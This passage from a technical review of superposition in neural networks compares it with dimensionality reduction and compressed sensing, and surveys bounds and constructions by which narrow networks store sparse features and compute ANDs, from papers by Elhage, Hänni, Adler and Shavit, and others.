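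Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, also shifts the balance toward the PCA-like solution. Storing n features separately and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that add up to about n, while projecting onto the principal components requires only m. In the text experiments, weight decay brought back clusters of related words that had faded as the networks became wider. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, so some of their feature geometry may resemble PCA more than the 2022 toy model suggests. However, a bag of words is much simpler than what a language model represents, and Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

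### Packing without a ReLU

The ReLU was essential in the 2022 experiments partly because the loss counted errors on inactive features as well as active ones. With a different loss, a linear network can represent many features in two dimensions.

Suppose a network represents 100 features as unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle. If one feature is active with value 1, the reading along its direction is exactly 1, so a loss that counts only the error on the active feature is zero. The other readings should all be 0, but those of the two neighboring features are 0.998. The ordinary loss, which counts all of these errors, would be 49, whereas a network that always output zero would have a loss of only 1.

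This example shows that packing doesn't require a ReLU. But computing the loss only on active features makes the task much easier, because it assumes we already know which feature is active. If only one feature is active at a time, the network could store all 100 in the same direction and still have zero loss. The stored number would give the active feature's value but not which feature it was.

Spreading the directions out helps when other features are weakly active. If the other 99 features each have a value of 0.05, they add 4.95 to the reading when all the directions are the same, but only −0.05 when the directions are evenly spaced around the circle, because their contributions nearly cancel. The active feature then has the largest reading, so a decoder can identify it by picking the largest, but this operation is nonlinear. For 100 uncorrelated features in two dimensions, a linear decoder's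 average R² can't exceed 0.02, whatever loss function is used for training.

The last step of a language model is similar to this example. It compares an activation vector with a direction for every token in the vocabulary, which usually has many more tokens than the vector has dimensions. A function called softmax then turns the readings into probabilities. Wrong tokens can have large readings without much harm, as long as the right token's reading is larger. Errors on inactive features matter more in the middle of a network, because the next layer may add up many of them.

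For features that are not strongly correlated, there has to be a nonlinearity somewhere between the stored vector and the recovered values. It can be a ReLU, a softmax or a search for the largest reading.

### What remains of "dimensionality reduction"

Dimensionality reduction, in the sense of PCA, describes superposition poorly when features are sparse and only weakly correlated. It is accurate for dense features, which the toy networks represent as PCA would, and for groups of features so strongly correlated that a linear decoder can recover them.

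But dimensionality reduction covers much more than PCA. Nonlinear autoencoders are also a standard method, and they can learn things besides superposition that PCA can't. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* gives an example in which the data contain a hidden direction that can't be detected from the covariances. A nonlinear autoencoder can find this direction, but a linear one learns nothing about it.

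Random projection, the method behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, is even closer to superposition. With a linear decoder, it recovers features no better than PCA does. If 10,000 uncorrelated features are projected into 500 dimensions, their average R² is at most 0.05. With a decoder that exploits sparsity, the same 500 numbers can be enough to recover every feature when only a few are active. This is compressed sensing. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes its toy model as solving a similar problem with a less powerful decoder, which consists of only one linear map and a ReLU. Unlike a random projection, the trained network adapts its directions to the data. It gives important features a larger share of the dimensions and puts features that never occur together in opposite directions.

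Critics who called superposition ordinary dimensionality reduction were right only if they included random projection with a sparse decoder, not just PCA. PCA's failure to describe superposition is not evidence that a small network simulates a larger one, because the toy autoencoder only stores and recovers values.

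## How many active features can be read back

The number of features a layer can store and recover depends on how many are active at once and on how powerful the decoder is. For a million features with ten active at a time, the estimates below of how many dimensions the layer needs range from about 115 to about 1,400, ignoring constant factors. All assume an activation vector h = Wx, where x lists the n feature values, at most k of which are nonzero.

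### Collisions

Two different feature vectors x and y produce the same activation vector if W(x − y) = 0, and no decoder can then distinguish them. If x and y each have at most k nonzero entries, their difference has at most 2k. A decoder can therefore distinguish all such vectors exactly when every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions.

The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane fail this test because they add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged. If all three features are active with the same value, h is the same as when none are active, whether that value is 1 or 100. Shi and colleagues point out that the decoding error therefore has no upper limit.

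If the values are never negative and at least one feature is off, some but not all decoders can recover the values. Suppose they are 1, 0.4 and 0. The readings along the three directions are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and a ReLU turns these into 0.8, 0 and 0, which misses the second feature. A decoder that subtracts the lowest reading from all three and divides by 1.5 gets exactly 1, 0.4 and 0. If negative values are allowed, no decoder can do this, because 0.6, 0 and −0.4 produce the same activation vector as 1, 0.4 and 0.

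### Compressed sensing

With perfect precision, 20 dimensions would be enough to represent any ten active features out of a million without collisions. But some sets of 20 directions would be so close to linearly dependent that a tiny error in h could completely change which features are read back. A useful guarantee therefore requires different sparse vectors to produce well-separated values of h.

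The restricted isometry property does this. For a given sparsity s, let δₛ be the smallest number such that

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

for every vector x with at most s nonzero entries. If δₛ is small, W nearly preserves the length of every s-sparse vector, so any s feature directions behave almost as if they were orthogonal. Applied to differences, a small δ₂ₖ means that W nearly preserves the distance between any two k-sparse vectors. (The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does the same for a finite list of points, but there are infinitely many sparse vectors.)

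The property comes from work on error correction. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, wanted to recover a message from a coded version with some entries corrupted by arbitrary amounts. Their unknown sparse vector was the list of errors. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, considered sparse signals such as images. In their terms, each coordinate of h is a measurement of x. They cite the earlier result that if δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ is below 1, choosing the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, among all vectors that W maps to h, recovers every k-sparse x exactly.

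In the 120-degree example with only the first feature active, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t) for every number t. The sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). Searching for the vector with the fewest nonzero entries would also work, but there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features from a million. Minimizing the sum of absolute values is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently.

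If the entries of W come from a normal distribution with variance 1/m, the condition holds with overwhelming probability for k up to a constant times m/log(n/m). The same W then works for every k-sparse input. Equivalently, m has to be on the order of k log(n/k). For n = 1,000,000 and k = 10, k log(n/k) is 10 × ln(100,000), or about 115.

Specifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, and for k of n features the number of bits grows like k log(n/k). The formula therefore implies that the layer needs dimensions roughly in proportion to the information it has to hold.

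Recovery also tolerates noise. Candes and colleagues proved that if h contains an error, the recovered vector is off by at most a constant times the error's length. The constant is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5. If x has many small entries besides its k largest, the bound becomes about 12 times the length of the error in h, plus about 8.8 times the sum of the absolute values of the small entries divided by √k. This second bound matters for neural networks because their features may not be exactly zero when they are irrelevant.

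### Why small pairwise overlaps are not enough

Earlier guarantees relied on μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Candes and colleagues quote one from Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, under which recovery is stable if k is at most (1/μ + 1)/4. When there are many more features than dimensions, the Welch bound prevents μ from being much below 1/√m, so this guarantee covers only about √m active features.

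The 2,048 directions in 1,024 dimensions described earlier, made of two orthogonal sets, have μ = 1/32. The guarantee covers eight active features, and some patterns with 32 collide, so no guarantee based on μ alone could cover more than about √m active features.

With 2,048 random directions in the same space, the largest cosine would be about 0.16, five times as large. Yet any 1,024 of them are linearly independent with probability 1, so two different patterns with up to 512 active features each cannot produce the same vector. In the set with smaller pairwise overlaps, patterns with fewer active features can produce the same vector, because the overlaps can add up systematically.

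### One fixed linear map

Sparse optimization solves a new problem for each input, but a neuron in the next layer can only apply its nonlinearity to a weighted sum of the activations, using the same weights for every input. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a layer needs for a single linear map to read every feature.

In their setting, feature values lie between −1 and 1, at most k are nonzero, and every reading has to be within ε of the true value for every such input. The storage directions and the reading directions may differ. They proved that a number of dimensions of order k² log n is enough for a fixed ε, and that at least the order of

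(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary. For a million features with ten active, k² ln n is about 1,400, compared with 115 for sparse optimization. The lower-bound formula gives about 500. These figures leave out the constants, which can be large. With a tolerance of ½, the proof that k² log n dimensions are enough actually requires about 22,000.

The lower bound holds only when ε is greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√n, which is 0.07 in this example. This is a minor restriction because a stricter tolerance can never reduce the number of dimensions needed.

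The proof of the lower bound constructs an input on which the decoder fails:

1. Form the n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j shows how strongly feature j affects the reading of feature i. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with such a diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If m is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k. In the example, these are groups of about 24,000.
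3. Since every such group contains an interfering pair, there must be many pairs in total. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, shows that some feature's reading is affected this strongly by at least 2k others.
4. At least k of those 2k effects have the same sign. Activate k such features and leave the original feature off. Its reading should be 0, but the interference exceeds ε.

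This argument also covers storage directions that overlap heavily, for which a bound on the cosines between them would prove nothing.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading does not improve the result much. Garg and colleagues considered features that are on or off, and required only that each output be positive exactly when its feature is on. They obtained the same lower bound for k below √n. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a feature's reading is sometimes higher when the feature is off than when it is on, no bias can separate the two cases.

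A ReLU decoder can still achieve a high R² where a linear one cannot, because it removes many small errors that lower R² but don't affect which features a threshold identifies as active. Suppose that each of a million features is on with probability 1 in 100,000, and that the layer has 1,500 random directions. The interference in a typical reading has a mean square of about 0.007, which is small compared with a value of 1 but more than 600 times the variance of such a rare feature. The best linear decoder therefore has an average R² of at most 0.0015, even though a threshold at ½ would usually identify the active features correctly. A nonlinearity can't fix a reading that is already on the wrong side of the threshold.

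### Typical inputs

The k² in the linear bound comes from the requirement that the decoder work on every sparse input, including the one constructed in the proof. Vompa considered a fixed set of active features and directions chosen at random without regard to it. Without noise, all n readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − q if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/q).

For the same million features, a tolerance of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, this estimate gives about 1,530 dimensions instead of 22,000. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. A slightly sharper version of the estimate closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

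Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy model's ReLU decoder. They asked only whether it identifies the right set of active features. If features are active at random and their directions are well spread out, it identifies the set with high probability for k up to about m/log n. If it has to work for every set, the limit on k is about √m.

In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' arrangement of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every cosine is 1/7 or −1/7, the decoder can recover every set of up to three active features but not every set of four. If a feature is off and its cosines with four active features are all 1/7, its reading is 4/7. If it is on and its cosines with three other active features are all −1/7, its reading is 1 − 3/7, which is also 4/7, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The decoder can still recover some larger sets, and they show one with six active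 features.

The formulas also give estimates of how many features could be active at once. The last column below assumes a million features and GPT-3's width of 12,288 dimensions. The formulas omit all constants, so only large differences between the estimates are meaningful.

| Decoder | Inputs on which it must work | Dimensions sufficient | Needed for k = 10 | Active features possible at GPT-3's width |
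|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | Every k-sparse input | k ln(n/k) | 115 | about 2,000 |
| One linear map | A typical k-sparse input | k ln n | 138 | about 900 |
| One linear map | Every k-sparse input | k² ln n | 1,400 | about 30 |

A language model is trained to do well on average, so the bound for typical inputs probably describes it better. But related features occur together in text rather than at random, and a network could make systematic errors on particular combinations that it doesn't make on typical inputs.

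### When more features means more active features

With k fixed, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with m/k. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives this growth for layers whose width is large compared with k log k, and finds that the constant in the exponent depends on the exact standard for recovery. The constant matters because doubling the exponent turns a million features into a trillion.

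However, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their toy model does not keep k fixed. Each of its features is active with a fixed probability p, so about pn are active at a time. Substituting k = pn into k log(n/k) gives

m ≈ n · p · ln(1/p),

again without the constant. Since p does not change, n is now proportional to m. Leaving out the constant, about 22 features fit per dimension when p is 1%, and about 145 when it is 0.1%.

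How many features a wider layer can hold depends heavily on whether the number active at a time stays fixed or grows in proportion to the total. According to the formula, 115 dimensions can hold a million features with ten active at a time. With 230 dimensions, a layer could hold 100 billion features if only ten were still active at a time. If each feature were instead active as often as before, the layer could hold two million, with 20 active at a time.

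A better decoder would not restore exponential growth. If features are active independently with a fixed probability, each one adds the same amount of information to x. Shi and colleagues note that m activations of limited range and precision can carry at most an amount of information proportional to m. Twice as many features therefore need about twice as many activations with any decoder.

Language probably lies between these cases, because the features that a wider model adds are likely to be rarer than the ones it already has. Suppose the i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i. The expected number of active features then grows like ln n, and the required width m grows like (ln n)². The number of features n would therefore grow exponentially with √m, which is faster than any power of m but slower than an exponential in m. Shi and colleagues review measurements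 in which token frequencies roughly follow this pattern, but nobody knows whether the features inside a model do.

### What a network's own layers can recover

Compressed-sensing algorithms show how much information about the features survives in h, but the next layer of a network can't run one in a single step. Elhage and colleagues used this difference to derive limits on their toy model from limits on compressed sensing. If W has the restricted isometry property and the toy model reconstructs every k-sparse input with a small enough error, the model can serve as part of a compressed-sensing algorithm, so m must be at least of order k log(n/k). An m of that order may still be too small for the toy model, because a compressed-sensing algorithm may recover features that the model's decoder cannot.

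A real layer also reads far fewer quantities than the bounds allow. Garg and colleagues observe that a next layer with m neurons computes only m linear readings. These can come from an exponentially large set of available features, but reading all n features at once would take n outputs, so no layer of the small network ever contains the full activation vector of the supposed larger one.

Several layers together could form a more powerful decoder. A typical iterative method reads all the features linearly, keeps the largest k estimates, computes the activation vector those estimates would produce and subtracts it from h. It then uses the remainder to correct the estimates, and repeats. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can implement a method of this general kind. The proof does not show that trained models do so, but if they do, their features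 could be packed too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read, because it makes its estimates in one step.

These results favor describing storage as dimensionality reduction. Candes and colleagues mention medical imaging as an application of compressed sensing, in which a computer reconstructs an image from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. There would be little reason to say that the scanner simulates a larger scanner. Recovering a network's features shows only that a decoder can read them at a single layer, not that the network matches the steps of a larger one. A layer can preserve the values of two features perfectly without computing whether both are active, and computing such new features for many pairs at once takes additional resources.

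## Proofs that a narrow network can compute a wider circuit

If superposition is the simulation of a larger network, a narrow network must carry out the wider network's steps as well as store its features. Since 2024, several papers have shown how this can work when the steps are simple logical operations on sparse features. They have also found limits on the kind of larger network a small one could be simulating.

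### Sharing neurons among ANDs

In these results a feature is either on (1) or off (0). A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two features a and b, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Other operations are then weighted sums of a, b and their AND. For example, "a or b" is a + b minus the AND, and "exactly one of a and b" is a + b minus twice the AND. But with one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair of a million features would take about 500 billion neurons.

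The construction by Hänni and colleagues makes each neuron work for many pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it outputs the number of its features that are on, minus one (or zero if none are on).
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

A small example with carefully chosen subsets shows how this works. Eight features are represented by the corners of a cube, and each of 14 neurons connects to four corners. Six neurons each connect to the corners of a different face, six to the corners of a different rectangle that cuts the cube diagonally, and two to the corners of a different regular tetrahedron formed by alternate corners of the cube. Any two features then share exactly three neurons, and any three share exactly one. The eight features form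 28 pairs, twice the number of neurons.

Suppose features A and B are on. The three neurons that connect to both each output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the reading for A AND B is 1. For A and a feature C that is off, one of the three shared neurons also connects to B and outputs 1, while the other two output 0, so the reading is ⅓. Two features that are both off give a reading of ⅓ or 0. A threshold of ½ therefore gives the correct answer for all 28 pairs.

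If C is also on, one of the three neurons for A and B outputs 2 instead of 1, and the reading for their AND is 4/3. The interference on false ANDs also grows. For the AND of A and a feature D that is off, B and C each add 1 to the total output of the three neurons, and the reading is 2/3.

| Features on | True AND | False AND with one of its features on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
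| 4 | 1.67 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.8 works for two or three active features. With four active features, the readout for a false AND is as high as the readout for a true AND with two, so no fixed threshold works for every case.

In the random version, each further active feature adds interference equal to the fraction of the pair's shared neurons that also connect to it. If every connection exists with probability p, this fraction is about p. A small p keeps interference low, but each pair then shares only about p²m neurons, and an average over too few neurons is unreliable. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²n/√m, so each pair shares about log⁴n neurons at any width. For a fixed number of active features and a permitted error ε, they need about log⁸n/ε² neurons.

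This grows very slowly with n, but Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸n, in base 2, is already about 25 billion for a million features. The formula overestimates the number of neurons needed, though. If at most two of the million features are on, 40,000 neurons with p = 0.05 are almost certainly enough. Two features then share about 100 neurons, of which about five also connect to any given third feature. The chance that some choice of two active features makes any false AND read ½ or more is less than one in a million.

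### When the inputs are in superposition too

Those 40,000 neurons still receive a million separate inputs, one per feature. In a narrow network, the layer would receive only an activation vector of m numbers. Hänni and colleagues therefore first read every feature linearly from the vector, then apply the same random connections. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both.

The difficulty is noise. With a fixed number of active features, each reading has an error of about 1/√m, and a neuron adds up about pn readings. If the errors have random signs, the total is about √(pn/m). Since p is about 1/√m, leaving out logarithms, the noise on each neuron is about

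√n / m^(3/4).

This is small only when m is larger than about n^(2/3).

The paper gives inconsistent widths, about n^(2/3) in its abstract and about √n in its theorem on superposed inputs. For a million features, these are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. At 1,000 neurons, the estimated noise is 5.6 and the signal is 1, so the proof sketch supports only the n^(2/3) width. Shi and colleagues repeat the √n figure for a single layer of ANDs and use n^(2/3) for deep circuits, but the noise estimate gives n^(2/3) for both.

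### Correcting errors between layers

A single layer can tolerate some interference, but errors can grow when each layer works on the output of the last. If every layer tripled an error of 0.01, it would reach 2.4 after five layers and drown out the signal. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. It works as follows:

1. Assign each feature a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with a random sign for each.
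2. Read every feature from the incoming vector and add the reading, with the chosen signs, to that feature's neurons.
3. Round the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase-shaped function built from several ReLUs.

If a neuron should receive 1 but receives 1.2, rounding restores the 1. The staircase is flat within ⅓ of each whole number, so it removes noise smaller than ⅓. Some errors remain where three or more active features share a neuron and their total is outside the range, but this is rare when features are sparse. The result stores the same features along new directions, with interference of about √(k/m).

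The noise at each neuron is again the sum of many small reading errors. For a fixed k, it is about √n/m^(3/4), so rounding works only if n is below about m^1.5. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, this limit is about 1.4 million features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A correction layer copies n features through m dimensions. No linear layer can do this exactly when n is greater than m. The correction layer can because it uses rounding, but only for sparse inputs.

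Hänni and colleagues emulate whole circuits by alternating the two kinds of layer. Each layer of the circuit has n logical gates with at most two inputs each, and at most k gates are on at once. If the circuit has L layers, the network needs 2L layers and a width of about n^(2/3)k². For fixed k, a network of width m can therefore emulate a circuit of width about m^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit this sparse.

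This gives "simulation" an exact meaning. Each step of the network matches a step of the circuit, and after each correction layer, a fixed linear decoder can read the circuit's entire state. The emulation also passes a limited version of the intervention test. If we replace the stored state with nearly any other state in which at most k features are on, the remaining layers compute what the circuit would compute from that state. The match fails if we switch on many more than k features.

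The proof has gaps, however. The appendix gives a detailed argument for error correction, but the theorem about circuits has only a short sketch. The sketch relies on a layer that can compute any chosen list of about n ANDs. The appendix proves this for lists in which no feature appears too often, then asserts without proof that any list splits into a few manageable ones. Other parts of the appendix are unfinished notes. The conclusion is still plausible, because a second construction achieves a smaller width when at most two features are on.

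Hänni and colleagues also mention weak evidence that a trained model corrects errors. Changes to GPT-2 Small's activations barely affect its output until they exceed a certain size.

### Computing takes more width than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives the second construction, a network that computes a given list of n' ANDs with both inputs and outputs in superposition. It needs a width of about √n' · log n' and a constant number of layers. Thresholding removes the noise completely, so any number of these networks can run in sequence without accumulating errors.

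Adler and Shavit's main technique gives each AND, rather than each feature, a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of the AND's inputs there. This works well for features that occur in few ANDs. A feature that occurs in very many would activate too many channels, so features in more than n'^(1/4) ANDs (about 32 when n' is a million) get their own reusable sets of neurons, much as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues.

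The network must be much wider if more than two features can be active at once. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by about k · 2ᵏ · log n, and k · 2ᵏ is already 10,240 for ten features. The earlier construction's factor of k² is much better for circuits with more active features.

Adler and Shavit also proved a lower limit on the width by counting the bits in a network's weights. Suppose that one architecture can perform any of N tasks, depending on its weights, and that Alice and Bob both know the architecture. Alice can tell Bob which task she has in mind by sending him the weights for it, because Bob can run the network on every possible input and identify the task from the outputs. The weights therefore encode a choice among N possibilities, which takes at least log₂N bits for almost all of the tasks.

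A list of n' different ANDs can be arranged in n'! orders, and each order is a different task. For a million ANDs, specifying the order takes log₂(n'!), or about 18.5 million bits. Storing these bits in one square matrix of 16-bit weights requires a width of at least 1,075 neurons. For a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, the width must grow at least as fast as √(n' log n'), so the construction is close to the best possible.

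A layer needs far less width to store a given number of features than to compute the same number of ANDs. For fixed k, the number of features it can store grows exponentially with m, while the number of ANDs it can compute from an arbitrary list grows no faster than m²/log m. At GPT-3's width, one square matrix of 16-bit weights has enough bits for about 96 million ANDs in any order, far fewer than the 20 trillion directions that fit at a tolerance of 0.1.

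Allowing mistakes doesn't help much. Adler and Shavit test the network on n' inputs, one for each pair in the list, with only the two features of that pair on. If the network may fail on 10% of these, the million ANDs still require about 14.5 million bits. (Testing on all inputs with two active features would be too easy. Nearly all of those pairs may be missing from the list, and a network that always output zeros would then usually be right.)

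Even if the order of the outputs is treated as only a matter of labels, choosing which million of the 500 billion pairs to compute still takes about 20.4 million bits. For unordered lists with errors, Adler and Shavit prove a weaker limit that grows in proportion to n', without the logarithm.

### What kind of larger network fits

The counting argument applies to a family of tasks, whereas computing the ANDs of all pairs of features is one fixed task, and nobody has to specify which pairs to include. This is why 40,000 neurons can compute 500 billion ANDs, although the formula √(n' log n') would suggest more than four million neurons. Adler and Shavit noticed that an early version of the all-pairs construction outperformed their limit, and mentioned that it kept its inputs out of superposition. Shi and colleagues' explanation, that the two results concern different tasks, is better because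 the counting proof makes no assumption about how the network represents its inputs.

The same argument limits which larger networks a small one could simulate. A small network with 10,000 neurons per layer and 16-bit weights has 1.6 billion bits in the weights between two layers. Suppose the larger network has a million neurons per layer, each connected to c neurons in the previous layer, and that different wirings compute different functions. Specifying the wiring alone takes all 1.6 billion bits at about c = 110, whereas c would be a million in a fully connected network.

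A small network can therefore simulate a much wider one only if the wider one has few connections or very regular ones. Sparse activity is not enough, because all the information in the wider network's weights has to fit into the small one's weights.

### Packing many small networks into one

A realistic larger network would contain circuits with several neurons and layers as well as simple ANDs. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) extends the idea to small networks of any kind. The post corrects an earlier version in which errors grew too quickly from layer to layer.

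One construction embeds T small circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network of width m. Side by side, the circuits would form a larger network with Td neurons per layer and no connections between circuits. Only k circuits are active on any input. Several neurons of the width-m network represent each circuit neuron, and a decoder averages their outputs. Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one of these representing neurons, which limits how much two circuits can interfere with each other.

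The main source of error appears only in the second layer, so an experiment with one layer of computation would miss it. Active circuits first leak small signals into inactive ones. The weights of the inactive circuits are still present in the network, so those circuits process the signals and pass them back to the active circuits as noise. This noise depends on the total number of circuits, not just on how many are active. To limit it, Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that inactive circuits ignore small inputs.

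The average error stays small if kTd²/m² is small. To keep the error small for every circuit and every input, k²Td² log(T)/m² has to be small. The number of circuits can therefore be at most about

T ≈ m²/(k²d²),

leaving out logarithms. The total number of weights in the circuits, Td² per layer, then has to be less than the m² weights of the large network, which agrees with the counting argument.

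The advantage over separate neurons can be modest at realistic sizes. With m = 12,288 and circuits ten neurons wide, a network without sharing could hold 1,228 circuits. The worst-case formula gives about 36,000 circuits when two are active at once and about 2,000 when ten are, if we include the logarithm, leave out other constants and allow the error to be as large as the signal. The average-case formula gives about 150,000 circuits when ten are active.

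Linsefors and Bushnaq also coded a small example by hand. They found that many practical details, which their calculation leaves out, depend on how individual circuits suppress noise.

### Average errors and perfect runs

A network that computes millions of functions will sometimes make mistakes. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards for limiting them. The first requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and the second requires every output to be correct with a probability approaching 1.

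In their model, a layer stores n features along random directions. A separate unit for each pair adds the readings of its two features and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 3/2. The model measures how many dimensions the stored vector needs for the next layer to compute ANDs directly from it. It does not show that a few neurons can compute many functions, because it has as many units as ANDs.

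The standards differ because the ANDs share readings. If interference makes one feature's reading unusually high, every pair that contains this feature is at risk, and many units fail together. For example, a layer that makes a billion errors on one input in a million and none on the others averages 1,000 errors per input, although it is almost always perfect.

The table gives the number of dimensions needed as a multiple of k ln n. The third column shows the limit when n is vastly larger than k.

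| Requirement | Threshold | Very large n | n = k⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors approach zero | 3/2 | 16 | 20 |
| All outputs almost always correct | 3/2 | 8 | 18 |
| Expected errors approach zero | Best | 4 | 13.3 |
| All outputs almost always correct | Best | 2 | 12.5 |

Geometrically, the first standard corresponds to a ball and the second to a box inside it. If the errors of all the pairs were independent, the most extreme combinations of two readings would lie on the ball. But pairs share readings, so the worst case is the largest reading error of one feature plus the largest of another, and these combinations fill the box.

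Li and colleagues confirmed the difference by simulation. In one case with 1,024 active features, all 4,096 random trials were perfect, but the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The total number of features in that case has 193 digits, far too many for any real network. At the more moderate n = k⁴, the two standards differ by only 11% at the fixed threshold and 7% at the best one, and the choice of standard matters less than choosing a better threshold.

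For simulation, the more relevant standard is that all outputs are correct on almost every input, because the next layer can then continue from the right state. A rare input that causes errors ruins only one run, however many errors it causes. Neither standard covers inputs chosen to cause errors. If the layer has to work for every set of k active features, it needs of order k² log n dimensions, as does reading stored features linearly.

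### Linear readings and thresholds

The constructions all need a nonlinear step because linear readings alone leave interference between features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if each feature contributes exactly 1 to its own reading, the squared interference averages at least the square of the Welch bound, even when the decoder reads features along different directions from the ones used to store them. A threshold can still recover exact answers from these readings.

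In the cube example, 28 ANDs share 14 neurons, so no choice of weights can bring the root-mean-square interference below 0.19. Averaging over the shared neurons gives 0.25. Yet with two features on, a threshold of ½ gives the correct answer for every AND.

Closeness to this lower limit is a poor measure of how well training has arranged a set of directions. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions came within 0.05% of it. A set reaches the limit exactly if the best linear decoder recovers every feature equally well, with an R² of m/n for each (assuming uncorrelated features of equal variance).

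They then examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 of them the decoders of sparse autoencoders. All were further from the limit than random directions of the same number and dimension, by up to 20%. Autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialized model came within 0.7% of random directions, so the difference came from what the trained models had learned. The published matrices also allowed 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions before at least one feature became impossible to detect reliably with a linear threshold rule. This is a worst case for a single feature, and typical inputs may cause no trouble.

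The random constructions in the proofs therefore spread features more evenly than these learned dictionaries do. An estimate based on random directions may be too optimistic for a real model, at least for the features that are hardest to read.

### Untrained layers already contain readable ANDs

Hänni and colleagues found that a linear decoder can read the AND of any two features from a layer even if the layer has no biases and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The decoder adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others.

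This works because of the ReLU. If only one of the two features is on, the sign of its weight is independent of the sign of the other feature's weight, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average. If both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the neurons whose outputs the decoder adds are more active on average than the ones it subtracts. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other features on, the result averages about 0.23 per neuron. After rescaling so that a true AND gives 1, a layer of 1,000 neurons has a typical error of about 0.1.

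An error of ε requires about 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of active features. This holds even when the inputs are in superposition, as long as n grows no faster than some fixed power of m. The limit of m^1.5 features therefore applies when a later layer has to correct many readings at once and compute with them, not when reading single ANDs from a random layer.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers can read seemingly arbitrary combinations of concepts from language models, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true. The model may never use these combinations.

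The result also weakens the argument that a network simulates a larger one if a linear decoder can recover the larger one's activations from the smaller one's. A fixed linear decoder can map the activations of a random layer to those of a much larger layer with one neuron for the AND of each pair of features. If that were enough, an untrained network would already be simulating the larger layer. But later parts of the network may not depend on these ANDs, and only interventions could show whether they do.

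## Whether training produces shared computation

The constructions in the previous section show that weights for shared computation exist, but a training algorithm still has to find them. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the loss. It finds shared computation only if sharing gives a lower loss and a series of small improvements leads there. Researchers have tested whether this happens in small networks with fewer neurons than they would need without sharing.

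### Absolute values with 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its n inputs. It passes them through m ReLU neurons and then through a second ReLU layer:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network that doesn't share neurons between features needs two neurons to compute |x| for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

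The team then used 100 features and 40 neurons, making each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. Each neuron responded to a single feature when features were dense. With enough sparsity, neurons responded to mixtures of features, and the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to one feature each, while some others became highly polysemantic.

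In one lightly shared network, the researchers worked out how two features, a and b, used the same neuron. Suppose, for example, that the neuron computes ReLU(2a − ½b), with output weights of ½ for a and 2 for b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the output for a but also a false 4 to the output for b. If a = 0 and b = −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to the output for b and a false ¼ to the output for a. Feature a therefore interferes with b more than b interferes with a.

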